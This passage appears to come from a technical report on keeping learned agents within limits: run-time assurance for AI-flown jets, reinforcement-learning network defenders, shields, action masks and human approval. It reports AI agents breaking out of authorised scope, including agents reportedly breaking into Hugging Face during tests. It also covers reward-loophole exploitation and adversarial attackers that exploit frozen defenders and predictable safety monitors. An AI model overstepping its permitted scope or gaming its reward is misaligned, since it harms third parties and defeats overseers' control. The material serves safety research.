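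Keeping two aircraft apart leaves even less time. If they were flying directly at each other with a closing speed of 1,200 miles per hour, they would go from 2,000 feet apart to 500 in 0.85 seconds. A safety pilot or a backup that took one second to respond would be too late. Either would have to start responding before the aircraft were 2,260 feet apart, and earlier still to leave time to turn away.

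The monitor also has to allow for what the other pilot might do. The Air Force's manual tells crews to assume that adversaries can't see them and may manoeuvre unpredictably. A monitor designed on the same assumption will take over earlier and sometimes interrupt passes that would have been harmless.

### Where the protection can fail

A run-time assurance system depends on its sensors. If the altimeter in the example reads 300 feet too high, the aircraft will drop to 4,720 feet before it levels out. Underestimating the rate of descent by 10% has almost the same effect. Engineers can allow for the largest error they expect, and *Enforcing Safety at Runtime for Systems with Disturbances* (2020) extends the method to systems that don't respond exactly as predicted. But a sensor error can be larger than expected, and if the monitor and the learned controller share that sensor, both will act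 on the wrong reading.

The monitor also enforces only the limits people give it. If DARPA had added run-time assurance to Falco with the 1,000-foot floor as its only limit, Falco could have continued its head-on passes, because nothing would have checked the distance between the aircraft. Engineers can take some limits from training manuals, but the risk from debris depends on what the aircraft has just shot and is harder to express as a formula.

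Limits can also conflict. Pulling up to avoid the ground may take the aircraft into the path of another. The backup needs an escape manoeuvre that respects all the limits at once, and checking each limit separately doesn't guarantee that such a manoeuvre exists.

The system can also switch too often. If the learned controller keeps commanding a descent, the backup pulls the aircraft up, the monitor returns control as soon as it is safe, and the learned controller pushes the nose down again. Control could alternate between the two several times a second. One remedy is to keep the backup in control until the aircraft has climbed well clear of the limit. Another is a filter that gradually changes the learned controller's commands as the aircraft approaches the limit, which the 2021 tutorial presents as the main alternative to a hard switch.

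Either remedy reduces performance somewhat, since engineers usually design a backup for safety alone. In combat, an opponent could exploit this by forcing the aircraft towards the altitude floor and waiting for a predictable pull-up. Lockheed's team saw something like the first step in the simulator, where one opponent caused the team's agent to hit the floor unusually often.

An agent that trains with the backup switched on may also learn to rely on it. If diving towards the floor helps it win and the backup always pulls it out, training will reinforce the dive. Suppose the backup fails once in every 10,000 takeovers. An agent that needs it once in 100 flights will average one such failure per million flights, but one that needs it 20 times a flight will average one every 500 flights.

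Designers can discourage this by penalising the agent during training whenever the backup takes over. They should also record every takeover in flight, including the ones that end safely. A sudden rise in takeovers after a software update would be a good reason to inspect the new agent, even if no aircraft had broken a limit.

Because the method doesn't depend on how the learned controller works, a team can replace the controller without verifying the backup again. This is a major advantage when software changes as quickly as it did on the X-62A. The team would still need to recheck the protection after changing the monitor, the backup, the sensors or the aircraft. US rules might separately require new tests of the whole weapon.

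### Flights since 2023

The X-62A continued its combat flights in 2024, and in May it carried Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall at more than 550 miles per hour while pursuing a crewed jet (Copp, 2024, *AI-controlled fighter jet takes Air Force secretary on historic ride*).

DARPA (2026) announced in July that an AI agent had flown a second type of test aircraft, an ordinary F-16 with an added autonomy kit. The kit connects the agent to the flight controls and sensors without changing the jet's core software, which makes it easier to test new agents on several aircraft. A pilot stays in the cockpit to monitor the agent and can switch between human and AI control, but still needs time to notice a problem and react.

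The X-62A has also begun to find targets with its own sensors. *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (D'Urso, 2026) reports that AI agents used an infrared pod to fly 27 intercepts over eight flights. *U.S. Air Force Test Pilot School Completes Two Accelerated X-62 VISTA Test* (Bennet, 2026) describes the aircraft as following AI commands within limits its users set. Infrared sensors measure direction well but don't directly measure distance, so a monitor that relied on them to keep aircraft apart would need a larger safety margin than one with the perfect information available in AlphaDogfight.

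DARPA's next programme, Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements, will use the modified F-16s to develop agents for combat between groups of aircraft beyond visual range. Run-time assurance can still keep these aircraft from colliding with the ground or one another. It is much less suited to preventing an agent from attacking the wrong target, because the monitor would have to distinguish right targets from wrong ones, and a backup manoeuvre cannot recall a missile after launch.

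## Network defence in simulation: training defenders against learned attackers

Run-time assurance suits an aircraft because engineers can state in advance which altitudes and distances are unsafe. On a computer network, the danger depends on what an intruder is doing, and the defender sees only part of that. Researchers have therefore tried to train defenders by reinforcement learning, almost entirely in simulators, because an agent can't practise against live intrusions on a working network.

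The most widely used simulator is CybORG, the basis of a series of public competitions called the CAGE challenges. *On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment* (2023) explains that a single blue agent defends a small company network in the first two challenges, and several agents protect a network of drones in the third. *Exploring the Efficacy of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Kiely, Ahiskali and colleagues, 2025) introduces the fourth, in which a team of blue agents defends a larger company network.

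### Hosts, actions and scoring

*Inroads into Autonomous Network Defence using Explained Reinforcement Learning* (Foley, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes the network in CAGE 2, which belongs to a manufacturing plant and has 13 computers, or hosts: five for ordinary users, three enterprise servers, the defender's machine, three operational hosts and the operational server, on which production depends. Firewalls stop the user hosts from connecting directly to the operational part of the network.

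The red agent starts with access to one user host, which the defender can't take back. To spread, it scans part of the network for hosts, scans a host for open services, exploits one of those services to get in, and gains administrator access. Once it has administrator access to the operational server, it can disrupt production.

The blue agent sees four bits for each host. Two give the latest suspicious activity (none, a scan or an exploit), and two give the intruder's access (none, user, administrator or unknown). This picture can be wrong, and actions sometimes fail at random. On each turn the agent chooses one of these:

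| Action | Effect |
|---|---|
| Monitor | Watches the network and changes nothing |
| Analyse | Inspects the programs running on a host |
| Remove | Stops malicious programs on a host |
| Restore | Returns a host to an earlier, clean state |
| Decoy | Starts a fake vulnerable service to catch the intruder |

Real security teams also isolate hosts from the rest of the network, but that isn't among the CAGE 2 actions.

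The best possible score is zero. Each turn, the defender loses 0.1 points for every ordinary host and 1 point for every server on which the intruder has administrator access. It also loses 10 points for each turn the operational server is disrupted and 1 point each time it uses Restore. Restoring a server therefore makes up for its penalty within a turn or so, while restoring an ordinary host takes ten turns to do so unless it also stops the intruder from spreading.

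### Learning the attacker's script

CAGE 2 tests defenders against three scripted red agents, one of which does nothing. B-line is given the network's layout and goes straight for the operational server. Meander explores one part of the network after another because it isn't given the layout.

A defender can score well against a script just by learning its habits. Foley and colleagues trained defenders against a single script and then tested them against both, over 1,000 games of 100 turns:

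| Defender | Average score against B-line | Average score against Meander |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on B-line, new design | −13.0 | −269.6 |
| Trained on B-line, older design | −16.8 | −201.1 |
| Trained on Meander, new design | −24.9 | −17.7 |
| Trained on Meander, older design | −123.9 | −30.4 |

The defender that performed best against B-line performed worst against Meander. The new Meander defender coped with both, probably because an attacker that wanders through the whole network exposes the defender to more situations than one that always takes the shortest route.

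The winner of CAGE 1 trained one policy for each script and a third policy to choose between them, according to *Beyond CAGE* (2022). Foley and colleagues replaced the third policy with a rule that identifies the attacker as Meander if it scans two different hosts in its first four moves. The rule identified both scripts correctly in every test game. It works well for the competition, but it is applied only once per game. An attacker that began like B-line and then started to wander would face the wrong defender for the rest of the game, and the table suggests how poorly that defender could perform.

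*On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment* found that this kind of hierarchy was the most effective approach among the CAGE 2 entries. The competition used two active attacker scripts, so a defender can score higher by telling them apart.

The fourth challenge also has a scripted attacker. For *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*, Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026) wrote a variant called Wrecker, which gains administrator access faster and spends more time doing damage. They ran it against KEEP and H-MARL Expert, the two defenders that other researchers usually compare their own with. KEEP's average score fell from −187 to −1,116, and H-MARL's fell from −136 to −843. Any defender would lose some points, because Wrecker is more destructive than the original attacker. But Wrecker was written by hand, without training, so an attacker optimised against either defender would probably do even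 more damage.

### Faults in the simulator and the score

CybORG has had bugs that could mislead a defender during training. Emerson, Bates and colleagues (2024) found in *CybORG++* that CAGE 2 mixed up some decoys and that only certain exploits reliably triggered the penalty for a compromised host. Some exploits also didn't appear in the defender's observations. The researchers think the bugs probably influenced the strategies of trained defenders, but they don't identify any defender that relied on one.

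The scoring has caused clearer problems. In *The Art of Digital Deception*, a master's thesis, Meijer (2024) trained a CAGE 2 defender that spent nearly half its turns restoring hosts, even when the intruder had no administrator access to them. A real company would not tolerate a defender that kept taking its servers offline, but the simulator deducted only one point each time. Meijer raised the penalty to five points.

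Meijer's attackers also found a loophole. They earned a reward for each new administrator access and lost nothing when the defender took it away. Some therefore compromised a host, waited for the defender to restore it and compromised it again, collecting the reward each time without approaching the operational server. Meijer stopped this by greatly increasing the reward for reaching and disrupting that server.

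Rice and colleagues found a different fault in CAGE 4, where some actions take several turns. If a blue agent receives a new order while it is still busy, the simulator discards the order without an error. It still deducts a point if the order was a Restore, a penalty missing from the challenge's published reward tables. KEEP and H-MARL avoid this by checking whether an agent is busy. When the researchers switched off H-MARL's check, it lost another 146 points a game, more than doubling its losses, even though the simulator carried out exactly the same actions.

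The penalty for Restores also affects comparisons between defenders. It accounts for about 40 of the roughly 51 points by which H-MARL outscores KEEP. Anyone who uses the scores to judge how well each defender keeps intruders out will therefore overestimate the difference.

### An attacker trained against one defender

After training the defender against both scripts for four million turns, Meijer froze it and trained an adversarial policy, like the one that beat KataGo. The attacker couldn't learn even the basic steps against a defender that fought back, so it first practised for 600,000 turns against one that only watched. It then trained for two million turns against the frozen defender.

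| Attacker | Games in which it gained administrator access to the operational server | Games in which it disrupted the server |
|---|---|---|
| Meander | 0% | 0% |
| B-line | 0.5% | 0.3% |
| Trained attacker | 99.7% | 40.6% |

These figures are for games of 100 turns. In games of 150 turns, the trained attacker disrupted the server about half the time, and a real intruder can usually wait longer than that.

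The attacker drew the defender to hosts it no longer needed by creating activity on them, which gave the attacker an extra turn elsewhere. Its mix of actions lay between those of the two scripts, except that it tried to disrupt the server more often. A monitor that only counted types of action might therefore have detected little until the attacker was already at the server.

The defender was not especially strong and would have placed around twelfth in CAGE 2. Meijer left tests against the winning entries to future work. Retraining the defender against this attacker would probably fix this weakness, but the Go experiments suggest that another attacker would find a new one. In double oracle, both sides retrain repeatedly, and neither trains only against its latest opponent.

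### How double oracle works

The procedure starts with a small pool of policies for each side, which might be the existing scripts and a few trained defenders. It then repeats these steps:

1. Play every defender in the pool against every attacker and record the average scores in a table.
2. Solve the table for an equilibrium, which gives each side a mixture of its policies.
3. Hold the attacker's mixture fixed and train a new defender against it. Do the same for a new attacker against the defender's mixture.
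4. Add each new policy to its side's pool if it does better than the equilibrium score.
5. Stop when neither side can find an improvement.

Suppose the pool contains two defenders and two attackers, and the defender earns these scores, which the attacker wants to keep low:

| | A1 | A2 |
|---|---|---|
| D1 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| D2 | 0.4 | 0.8 |

If the defender plays D1 with probability p, it averages 0.4 + 0.5p against A1 and 0.8 − 0.5p against A2. The attacker will choose the attack that gives the defender the lower average, so the defender does best where the two are equal. That happens at p = 0.4, where both are 0.6. By the same reasoning, the attacker plays A1 half the time, which holds either defender to 0.6, so the value of the game is 0.6.

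Now the attacker's training produces A3, against which D1 earns 0.6 and D2 earns only 0.1. The defender's mixture averages 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.3 against it, half of what it expected. A3 joins the pool. The defender's score against A3 is 0.1 + 0.5p, which equals its score against A2 at p = 0.7. The defender then plays D1 more often and the attacker stops using A1. Next, the defender's training might produce D3, which earns 0.7 against A1 and 0.5 against each of the others. The solution changes again:

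| Latest addition | Defender plays | Attacker plays | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | D1 40%, D2 60% | A1 50%, A2 50% | 0.60 |
| A3 | D1 70%, D2 30% | A2 50%, A3 50% | 0.45 |
| D3 | D3 always | A2 50%, A3 50% | 0.50 |

The value falls when the attacker improves and rises when the defender does, so it is a poor measure of progress on its own. A1 also has to stay in the pool even though it is unused, because a later defender might be weak against it.

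When the training in step 3 finds exact best responses, the procedure converges to an equilibrium of the full game, as *A Scalable Approach to Solving Simulation-Based Network Security Games* (2026) explains. The guarantee requires each side to have a finite number of possible policies. *Adversarial Deep Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Moving Target Defense* (2019) notes that in network defence this number is finite but far too large to search. Even a single turn can offer too many choices. In the simulator that *CyGym* (2025) describes, an action can apply to any subset of the devices, and a network of 13 devices has 8,192 subsets, while one of 30 has over a billion.

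Researchers therefore use reinforcement learning to find approximate best responses, and often stop each training run after a fixed number of updates. If A3 in the example is only approximately the best attacker, the defender's first mixture would score at most 0.3 against the best one, and might score 0.2 or lower.

### Palmer and colleagues' experiments

Palmer, Swaby and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis of Autonomous Cyber-Defence Agents*, used double oracle to compare ways of training defenders. Their version, multiple response oracles, lets several learning methods produce candidates in each round. The comparison then covers methods as well as individual agents, and a weakness in one method is more likely to be found because other methods can exploit it.

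*AI vs. AI* (Miles, 2024), a poster on the same framework, gives results from two simulators. On the poster, exploitability is how much red gains by switching from its current mixture to the best attacker that training can find. In the example above, it would be 0.60 − 0.30 = 0.30.

| Simulator | How the red agent learned | Exploitability at the start | Exploitability at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
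| CAGE 2 | PPO, a common policy-gradient method | 39.52 | −12.50 |
| PrimAITE | Genetic algorithm, which varies and selects policies | 0.01938 | 0.0036 |

The two simulators score games on different scales, so only the changes within each row are comparable. In PrimAITE, exploitability fell by 81%. In CAGE 2, Miles interprets the negative result to mean that red could not find a successful response, which was the aim.

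True exploitability can't be negative, however, because red could always keep playing its current mixture and do no worse. A result of −12.50 means the newly trained attacker did 12.5 points worse than the attackers already in the pool. The defender may have become very hard to exploit, or the attacker's training may have failed. In Go, a version of KataGo similarly seemed robust when two adversaries failed against it, but a third beat it in most games.

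The random seed used in training can also make a large difference. Rice and colleagues repaired some faults in KEEP's training program, then retrained KEEP from scratch three times with different seeds. The defenders' average scores ranged from −317 to −190. If training an attacker is equally unpredictable, a team can conclude little from one failed run, so it could train several attackers in each round and keep the best.

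The scores in the table are estimates as well. In CAGE 4, Rice and colleagues found that the scores from two runs of the same policy on the same 100 network seeds could differ by up to 14.9 points, because the policy picks some of its actions at random. With differences that large, double oracle can add a new policy that is no better than the old ones.

The procedure requires a lot of computation. Ten rounds take 20 full training runs with one learning method per side, and 60 with three. If each side starts with one policy and keeps every candidate, the table grows to 121 pairings with one method per side and 961 with three, and each pairing needs many games.

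Palmer and colleagues reduce the cost of each training run with potential-based reward shaping. It gives the agent an extra reward at each step of

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where Φ is an estimate of how promising a state is, s and s′ are the states before and after the action, and γ is the weight that the agent gives to a reward one step later. For an attacker, Φ might be the number of hosts it controls. In the discounted total for a game, the intermediate terms cancel, so as long as Φ is zero at the end, the extra rewards don't change which policy is best. They only give the agent earlier feedback. Meijer's attackers could collect the same reward repeatedly because they paid nothing when they lost a host. With this formula, losing the host would cancel the gain.

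### Understanding and predicting a learned agent

Researchers can investigate what a defender has learned, which a low exploitability estimate doesn't show, by removing one kind of information from its observations and measuring how much worse it does. Foley and colleagues tried this method, called feature ablation, on their trained defenders. The Meander defender's average score fell from about −18 to −781 without the bits for the intruder's access, and to −45 without the information about scans.

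Foley and colleagues also used Shapley values, which divide an agent's output among its inputs. The method reveals the inputs in every possible order and averages the change each one makes. Suppose access information alone raises an agent's preference for restoring a host by 6, scan information alone raises it by 2, and both together raise it by 10. Access information adds 6 if it comes first and 8 if it comes second, so its share is 7, and scan information gets the other 3. In their defenders, access information again mattered most.

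They take this as a sign that the defenders were trying to remove intruders rather than pursuing a side effect of the reward. That is plausible, but a defender that had memorised B-line's route would also rely on the access bits, to tell how far along the route the intruder was. Ablation is more useful for finding what a defender depends on than for inferring its goal. These defenders depend heavily on information that an attacker can partly control. Emerson and colleagues also found that CAGE 2 sometimes got this information wrong.

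Another approach is to predict an agent's next action from its past actions. Foley and colleagues recorded each attacker's actions, their outcomes and the hosts involved, and drew them as a graph of which step followed which. A simple model can also use such records to predict targets, by counting how often the agent chose each kind of host in similar situations and ranking the possible next hosts accordingly. Wrecker, for example, puts 64% of the weight in choosing its next host on hosts where it already has administrator access, so a model built from enough of its records would predict that it will return to them.

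Wrong predictions also give information about the attacker. When the standard CAGE 4 attacker has user access to a host in a part of the network it hasn't yet searched, it escalates its access 50% of the time and looks for other hosts the rest of the time. Wrecker escalates 90% of the time. Wrecker is therefore 1.8 times as likely as the standard attacker to escalate once, and about 19 times as likely to escalate five times in a row. An analyst who saw five escalations in a row would have good reason to doubt that the attacker was the standard one.

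The same method works on a defender. If a model that predicts which hosts the defender will restore suddenly starts to fail after an update, the defender's policy has probably changed in a way that somebody should examine. But an attacker that knows about the model can behave predictably until an unexpected action would help it. The records are also much better in a simulator, which logs every red action, than on a real network, where analysts have to infer those actions from alerts.

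Language models may make the policies easier to inspect. In one recent form of double oracle, a language model replaces reinforcement learning in step 3 and writes each new policy as a program that people can read. An analyst could then look for a rule such as "two scans mean Meander" in the code instead of inferring it from thousands of games. But the responses are still approximate, so readable code doesn't restore the guarantee.

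### From simulation to real networks

Rice and colleagues know of no defender in production that learned its response policy through reinforcement learning. Companies do automate responses, but they use written playbooks that isolate or restore a host when a known signature appears. Nearly all the evidence for learned defenders comes from simulators and from small emulated networks, which run real software on virtual machines.

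CybORG includes an emulator with the same actions as its simulator. Miles describes a similar simulator and emulator called CAESAR, whose designers based its actions on real security tools. Training in CAESAR's simulator was more than 1,000 times faster than in a real system, and by October 2024 the team had successfully transferred agents from the simulator to the emulator for the first time. This is an advance, but an emulator's designers still choose the machines, the attacks and the background activity.

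Training on varied networks seems to help defenders. For the same project, the language model GPT-4 generated 80 network layouts averaging 24 computers each. The more layouts defenders trained on, the better they did on layouts they hadn't seen. Training on many layouts reduces the risk that a defender memorises one network, but these layouts are much smaller than a large company's network, which has thousands of machines.

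Background activity may be a harder problem. The official CAGE 2 evaluation left out the simulator's green agent, which imitates ordinary users. Without it, all observed activity comes from the attacker, so a defender can respond to everything without interrupting legitimate work. Meijer included the green agent and suggests that this is one reason the defender scored only moderately by the competition's standards. On a real network, most alerts are noise and a wrong Restore can interrupt a hospital or a factory, so operators would also have to decide which actions the agent may take without permission.

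Miles expects military defenders to operate in places where poor connections and security rules make retraining difficult, against adversaries with the resources to develop new attacks. Such a defender would effectively be frozen while its opponents kept learning, as KataGo and Meijer's defender were when they lost.

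## Network defence in service: limits on what the defender may do

Miles worked on Autonomous Resilient Cyber Defence (ARCD), a four-year British programme that the government's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory funded from 2021. It aimed to give future military ships, vehicles and networks autonomous defenders, because the armed forces can't post a cyber specialist to every platform at the front. Machine learning was already common in products that detect attacks, so the programme concentrated on containing the intruder and getting the systems working again after detection.

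When a defender can act on what it detects, a false alarm that would otherwise waste an analyst's time may lead it to cut off a server that a ship's crew needs.

### What the programme built

By 2024, ARCD had run twenty projects on its more developed ideas, mostly in simulators. One trained agents to protect a convoy in which driverless supply vehicles follow a crewed one. The agents earned 5 points for each vehicle that arrived on time with its cargo, 4 if it was late, 2 if it arrived without the cargo and nothing if it never arrived. Removing malware earned nothing by itself, so an agent couldn't gain points by shutting a vehicle down to keep it free of malware. The trained agents did better than agents that acted at random, but that is a weak baseline.

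Another project simulated the system that controls a ship's engines and chilled water. A single defender rarely won, but teams of defenders found winning strategies more than 95% of the time, even when they saw only three quarters of the alerts. In one team, one agent came to specialise in containing infections and the other in removing them, although nobody had assigned these roles.

The most realistic trial used a physical network of sensors, a small robot, laptops and servers. A learned defender faced a real attack on this network and blocked the connections the attacker was using instead of disconnecting whole machines. The researchers judged its responses comparable to a human defender's. This is better evidence than a simulator score, but it comes from one small network.

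In a simple scenario, a learned defender outscored a rule-based one in only about half of the cases. An experienced specialist had helped to write the rules. The programme's trained defenders had protected networks of at most about 20 computers, although in early results one kind of agent trained on nine computers won 88% of its games on a network of 50. The researchers expected that people would have to stay involved before anyone trusted such a defender with a safety-critical system.

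### Testing a defender when nobody is attacking

The British defence company QinetiQ developed the programme's six-phase test and evaluation process, which runs in cycles. In each cycle, the evaluators look for evidence about the main risks, update their estimates and send the agent back for improvement. In April 2025, QinetiQ described a demonstration in which it independently evaluated defenders that three other companies had trained.

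The evaluators tested the defenders in the simulator PrimAITE and then moved the best one to a more realistic environment called PalisAIDE. Both represented a military communications network with two types of attacker and several types of user. The users' work supported four mission objectives, and the main measure was whether they could meet them. The evaluators compared an undisturbed network with one under attack and checked how well the defender restored the attacked network. They also ran the defender without an attack to find any harm it caused by itself.

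Suppose such a test gave these rates of mission success:

| | Without the defender | With the defender |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 98% | 95% |
| Attack | 50% | 90% |

The defender saves 40 of every 100 missions that come under attack, but it spoils 3 of every 100 that don't. It saves more missions than it spoils only if attackers strike more than about 7% of missions. A test with an attack in every game would make this defender look like a large improvement, however rare attacks are in service.

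A defender can lose those three missions in several ways. *Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Lohn, Knack and colleagues, 2023) gives the extreme case of an agent that keeps malware off every system by turning every system off. More often, a defender would mistake ordinary activity for an intrusion and isolate a machine that somebody was using. An intruder who can't break into a server could also make it look compromised so that the defender may take it offline.

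QinetiQ's evaluators found that configuration differences between the two environments affected the defender's performance, and concluded that more varied training could make it more robust. The company listed further work before deployment, including standards for accepting an agent, better cooperation between agents and human operators, and tools for installing agents on military systems. The demonstration therefore showed that the testing process could work, but did not establish that the defender was ready. Two years earlier, Lohn and colleagues had found no autonomous cyber defence system in operational use.

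### Action masks

Testing can reveal that a defender sometimes disconnects an essential server, but something else has to stop it. The simplest method is an action mask, a list of the actions that the agent may not take at the moment. A policy network normally gives each action i a score zᵢ and turns the scores into probabilities:

π(i) = exp(zᵢ) / Σ exp(zⱼ)

A mask restricts the sum to the allowed actions and gives every forbidden action a probability of exactly zero. Suppose a network gives 50% to monitoring, 20% to analysing a host and 30% to isolating the login server. If the mask forbids the isolation, the other two probabilities become 0.5/0.7 and 0.2/0.7, or about 71% and 29%. The mask blocks a forbidden action no matter how much the agent expects to gain from it, unlike the penalty for unusual actions in Diplomacy, which a large enough expected gain can outweigh.

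ARCD uses masks mainly to help agents learn when there are too many actions to explore. Masks help because the agent spends no training on actions it can never take, which is also a reason to apply them from the start. If a team adds a mask only after training, and the network gives the forbidden action a 99% probability, the agent will choose among actions that share the remaining 1%. Training may have done little to rank those actions, since the agent rarely chose them.

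A mask blocks specific commands, but other commands can do the same damage. If a mask forbids only isolating the login server, the defender can still restore it from a backup, which also takes it offline for a while. A fixed list of blocked commands also can't limit a total. For example, it may be acceptable to isolate any one workstation but not five at once.

### Training with a limit on cost

Constrained training handles totals by measuring the harm the agent does and limiting the average. Designers define a cost, such as minutes of lost service, separately from the reward. Training then looks for the policy that maximises

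expected reward, subject to expected cost ≤ d

where d is the limit. A common way to do this is to maximise

expected reward − λ × (expected cost − d)

and to adjust the multiplier λ after each batch of episodes:

new λ = max(0, λ + η × (average cost − d))

Here η sets the size of the adjustment. When the agent exceeds the limit, λ rises and cost weighs more heavily. When the agent is under the limit, λ falls, but never below zero.

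Suppose the limit is one minute of lost service per episode, η is 0.1 and λ starts at zero. Isolating a certain host earns the agent 5 points but causes two minutes of lost service, so it raises the agent's net score as long as λ is below 2.5. If the agent averages three minutes of lost service, λ rises by 0.2 after every batch and passes 2.5 after 13 batches, after which isolating the host lowers the net score. The designers didn't have to guess the right penalty in advance, but the agent broke the limit throughout those 13 batches, which is a good reason to train it in a simulator.

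The limit applies to an average, and an average can conceal a disaster. One defender might interrupt service for one minute in every episode. Another might cause no interruption in 99% of episodes and a 100-minute interruption in the other 1%. Its average cost is

0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × 100 = 1

so it satisfies the limit exactly as well as the first, and λ doesn't rise. A ship's crew would hardly notice the first defender, but could lose control of the engines for well over an hour with the second.

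Designers can instead limit the probability of a long interruption. If each episode scores 1 when more than ten minutes of service are lost and 0 otherwise, the expected score is that probability. With a limit of one in a thousand, the second defender exceeds it by a factor of ten. But rare events take a lot of testing to rule out. If a defender causes no long interruptions in 3,000 test episodes, the 95% upper confidence bound on their probability is still about one in a thousand.

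The limit also may not hold in service. Suppose false alarms trigger the 100-minute interruption and are five times as common on the real network as in the simulator. The average interruption time then rises to five minutes. If the team has frozen the policy, changing λ no longer affects what it does.

### Shields

A shield checks each action the agent proposes against a formal rule, and blocks any action after which a violation could become unavoidable. It does for a list of separate actions what run-time assurance does for an aircraft. Engineers can build one like this:

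1. They write down the rule, along with a model of how the agent's actions and outside events change the network.
2. They discard every state of the network that breaks the rule.
3. They also discard any state in which, whatever the agent does, events could take the network into a discarded state. They repeat this until no more states drop out.
4. In service, the shield allows an action only if every outcome in the model is one of the remaining states.

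In a network of ten hosts, one of which is the login server, a rule might allow the agent to isolate at most two hosts at once and never the login server. Each host is either connected or isolated, so the network has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible states. The rule permits 46 of them: one with every host connected, nine with one host isolated, and 36 with two isolated.

If isolation takes effect immediately and only the agent can isolate hosts, all 46 states survive the third step, because the agent can always stay within the rule by doing nothing. The shield then works as follows:

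| Hosts already isolated | Further isolations allowed | Further isolations blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | Any of the nine ordinary hosts | The login server |
| One | Any of the eight other ordinary hosts | The login server |
| Two | None | All eight connected hosts, including the login server |

The third step matters when actions take time. Suppose isolating or reconnecting a host takes three turns, and nobody can cancel an isolation order. The agent orders the isolation of host 2 on turn 1, host 3 on turn 2 and host 4 on turn 3. No host is offline when the agent gives these orders, so a program that counted only isolated hosts would allow all three. The hosts go offline on turns 4, 5 and 6. The agent can't order host 2's reconnection until turn 4, so host 2 comes back online on turn 7, one turn too late. The violation became unavoidable when the agent gave the third order, so the shield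 has to block that order, which it can do by counting hosts with a pending isolation as already offline.

Events outside the agent's control also count against the allowance. If an antivirus program can isolate one ordinary host without approval, the shield must reserve one isolation for that program and allow the agent only one.

An intruder who knows the rule can exploit it by making a lot of noise on two unimportant hosts, getting the defender to isolate both, and then moving to a third. The defender can try to clean the third host, but must reconnect one of the first two before isolating it. Meijer's trained attacker distracted its opponent in a similar way. A higher limit would let the defender isolate more hosts, but would also let a mistaken defender do more damage.

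### A harm outside the rule

Suppose the login server checks passwords against a database on host 6. The agent detects unusual traffic from host 6 and isolates the host. The shield allows the action because only one host is offline and the login server is still connected, but nobody can log in without the database.

The engineers could add host 6 to the rule, or write a better rule, such as "users must always be able to log in". To enforce the better rule, the shield would need a map of which services depend on which hosts, and the map would have to stay correct as administrators moved databases and added servers. The shield would enforce the rule just as strictly if the map were out of date.

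A shield also can't make the agent useful, because a defender that ignores every intrusion still follows the rule, even while the intruder shuts down the login server.

QinetiQ's test with no attacker could expose the database problem even if nobody had anticipated it. If the defender isolated host 6 during the test, users would fail to log in and their missions would suffer. The evaluators could trace the failures to the isolation, and the engineers could extend the rule. But this works only if the tests include the dependency and happen to trigger the mistake. The tests would miss a database that exists on the real network but not in the simulator.

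### When a person has to approve

When a harm can't be written into a rule, an organisation can require a person to approve the action. Lohn and colleagues, from research centres at Georgetown University and the Alan Turing Institute, discussed this with 23 experts from government, industry and universities. They note that even human defenders rarely have full authority to act without further approval.

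They mainly propose matching an agent's authority to the risk of each decision. Policymakers would set targets for capability and trustworthiness, and an agent would have to meet higher targets before taking riskier actions alone. They suggest ranking actions by their complexity and the damage a mistake would do, on a scale like the one for self-driving vehicles. Each level could have its own testing requirements. For example, briefly stopping a service and permanently wiping a user's computer are both risky, but only the first is easy to reverse. The thresholds might also change with the threat, as the American military's DEFCON alert levels do.

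The report gives no numbers for the thresholds and leaves open whether some actions should always need a person's approval. It does say that operators would need the agent to keep a record of its decisions and reasons, give them an accurate picture of the situation, and let them redirect it or shut it down.

An agent that has to wait for approval at every step loses its main advantage, speed. On the eve of Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022, attackers released HermeticWiper, a program that makes computers unusable. Engineers had analysed it within hours, but it was still disabling Ukrainian computers at least a month later. Other attacks leave more time for approval, because large files take a while to copy and an intruder may move slowly to avoid detection. A defender may also be able to slow the network down to give people time to respond.

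A rough calculation shows where approval is worth the delay. Suppose a person takes ten minutes to answer and always answers correctly. If the attack is real, those ten minutes cost 20 hours of lost work. If it is a false alarm, isolating a laptop wastes one hour, and isolating the server that handles all the organisation's orders wastes 500. Let p be the probability that the attack is real. Acting immediately is better when

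20p > (1 − p) × cost of a mistake

That is true for the laptop whenever p is above about 5%, but for the server only when p is above 96%. The agent should therefore isolate most suspicious laptops by itself and usually ask before isolating the server.

The figures would change with the attack. If the malware were a wiper that could cause the loss of 2,000 hours of work in ten minutes, the threshold for the server would fall to 20%. This is the argument for giving agents more authority in an emergency, but doing so would also give attackers a reason to fake one. An intruder who could make ordinary activity look like a wiper might get the agent to disconnect the server without asking anyone. A shield could still enforce the limits that the organisation never wants to relax, whatever the alert level.

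### GPT-6 Cyber and trained scope

Masks and shields work outside the policy, but a developer can instead train a model to respect limits that its users state in words. The best recent figures on this come from GPT-6 Cyber, a version of OpenAI's general model GPT-6 Astra that looks for weaknesses on behalf of defenders. OpenAI released it in November 2026. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes the model as trained to find and confirm exploitable vulnerabilities while staying within the scope that researchers set, which is the list of systems they have permission to attack.

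Riley (2026) recounts in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber, an Astra model* that in July, agents in OpenAI's test environments broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while working on an assigned task. OpenAI's test of scope draws on that incident. OpenAI gives the model a hard problem and deliberately leaves the supporting services around it poorly protected. An attack on any of these services counts as a violation. OpenAI had already included a test of this kind in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) in September.

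| Model | Safety instructions | Runs that went out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, the predecessor | None | 5.51% |
| GPT-6 Cyber | None | 0.07% |
| GPT-6 Cyber | Included | None observed |

Training cut the rate by a factor of nearly 80 on a test designed to provoke violations. Ordinary assignments probably provoke fewer, but a customer may run the model thousands of times. At a rate of 0.07%, there is an even chance of at least one violation in about 1,000 runs. The strength of the zero result as evidence depends on the number of runs. Showing at 95% confidence that the instructions had brought the rate below 0.07% would take about 4,300 runs without a violation.

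The test also measures only how often the model strays when nobody is trying to make it do so. The Go experiments suggest that an opponent who searches for weaknesses will find failures that ordinary testing misses.

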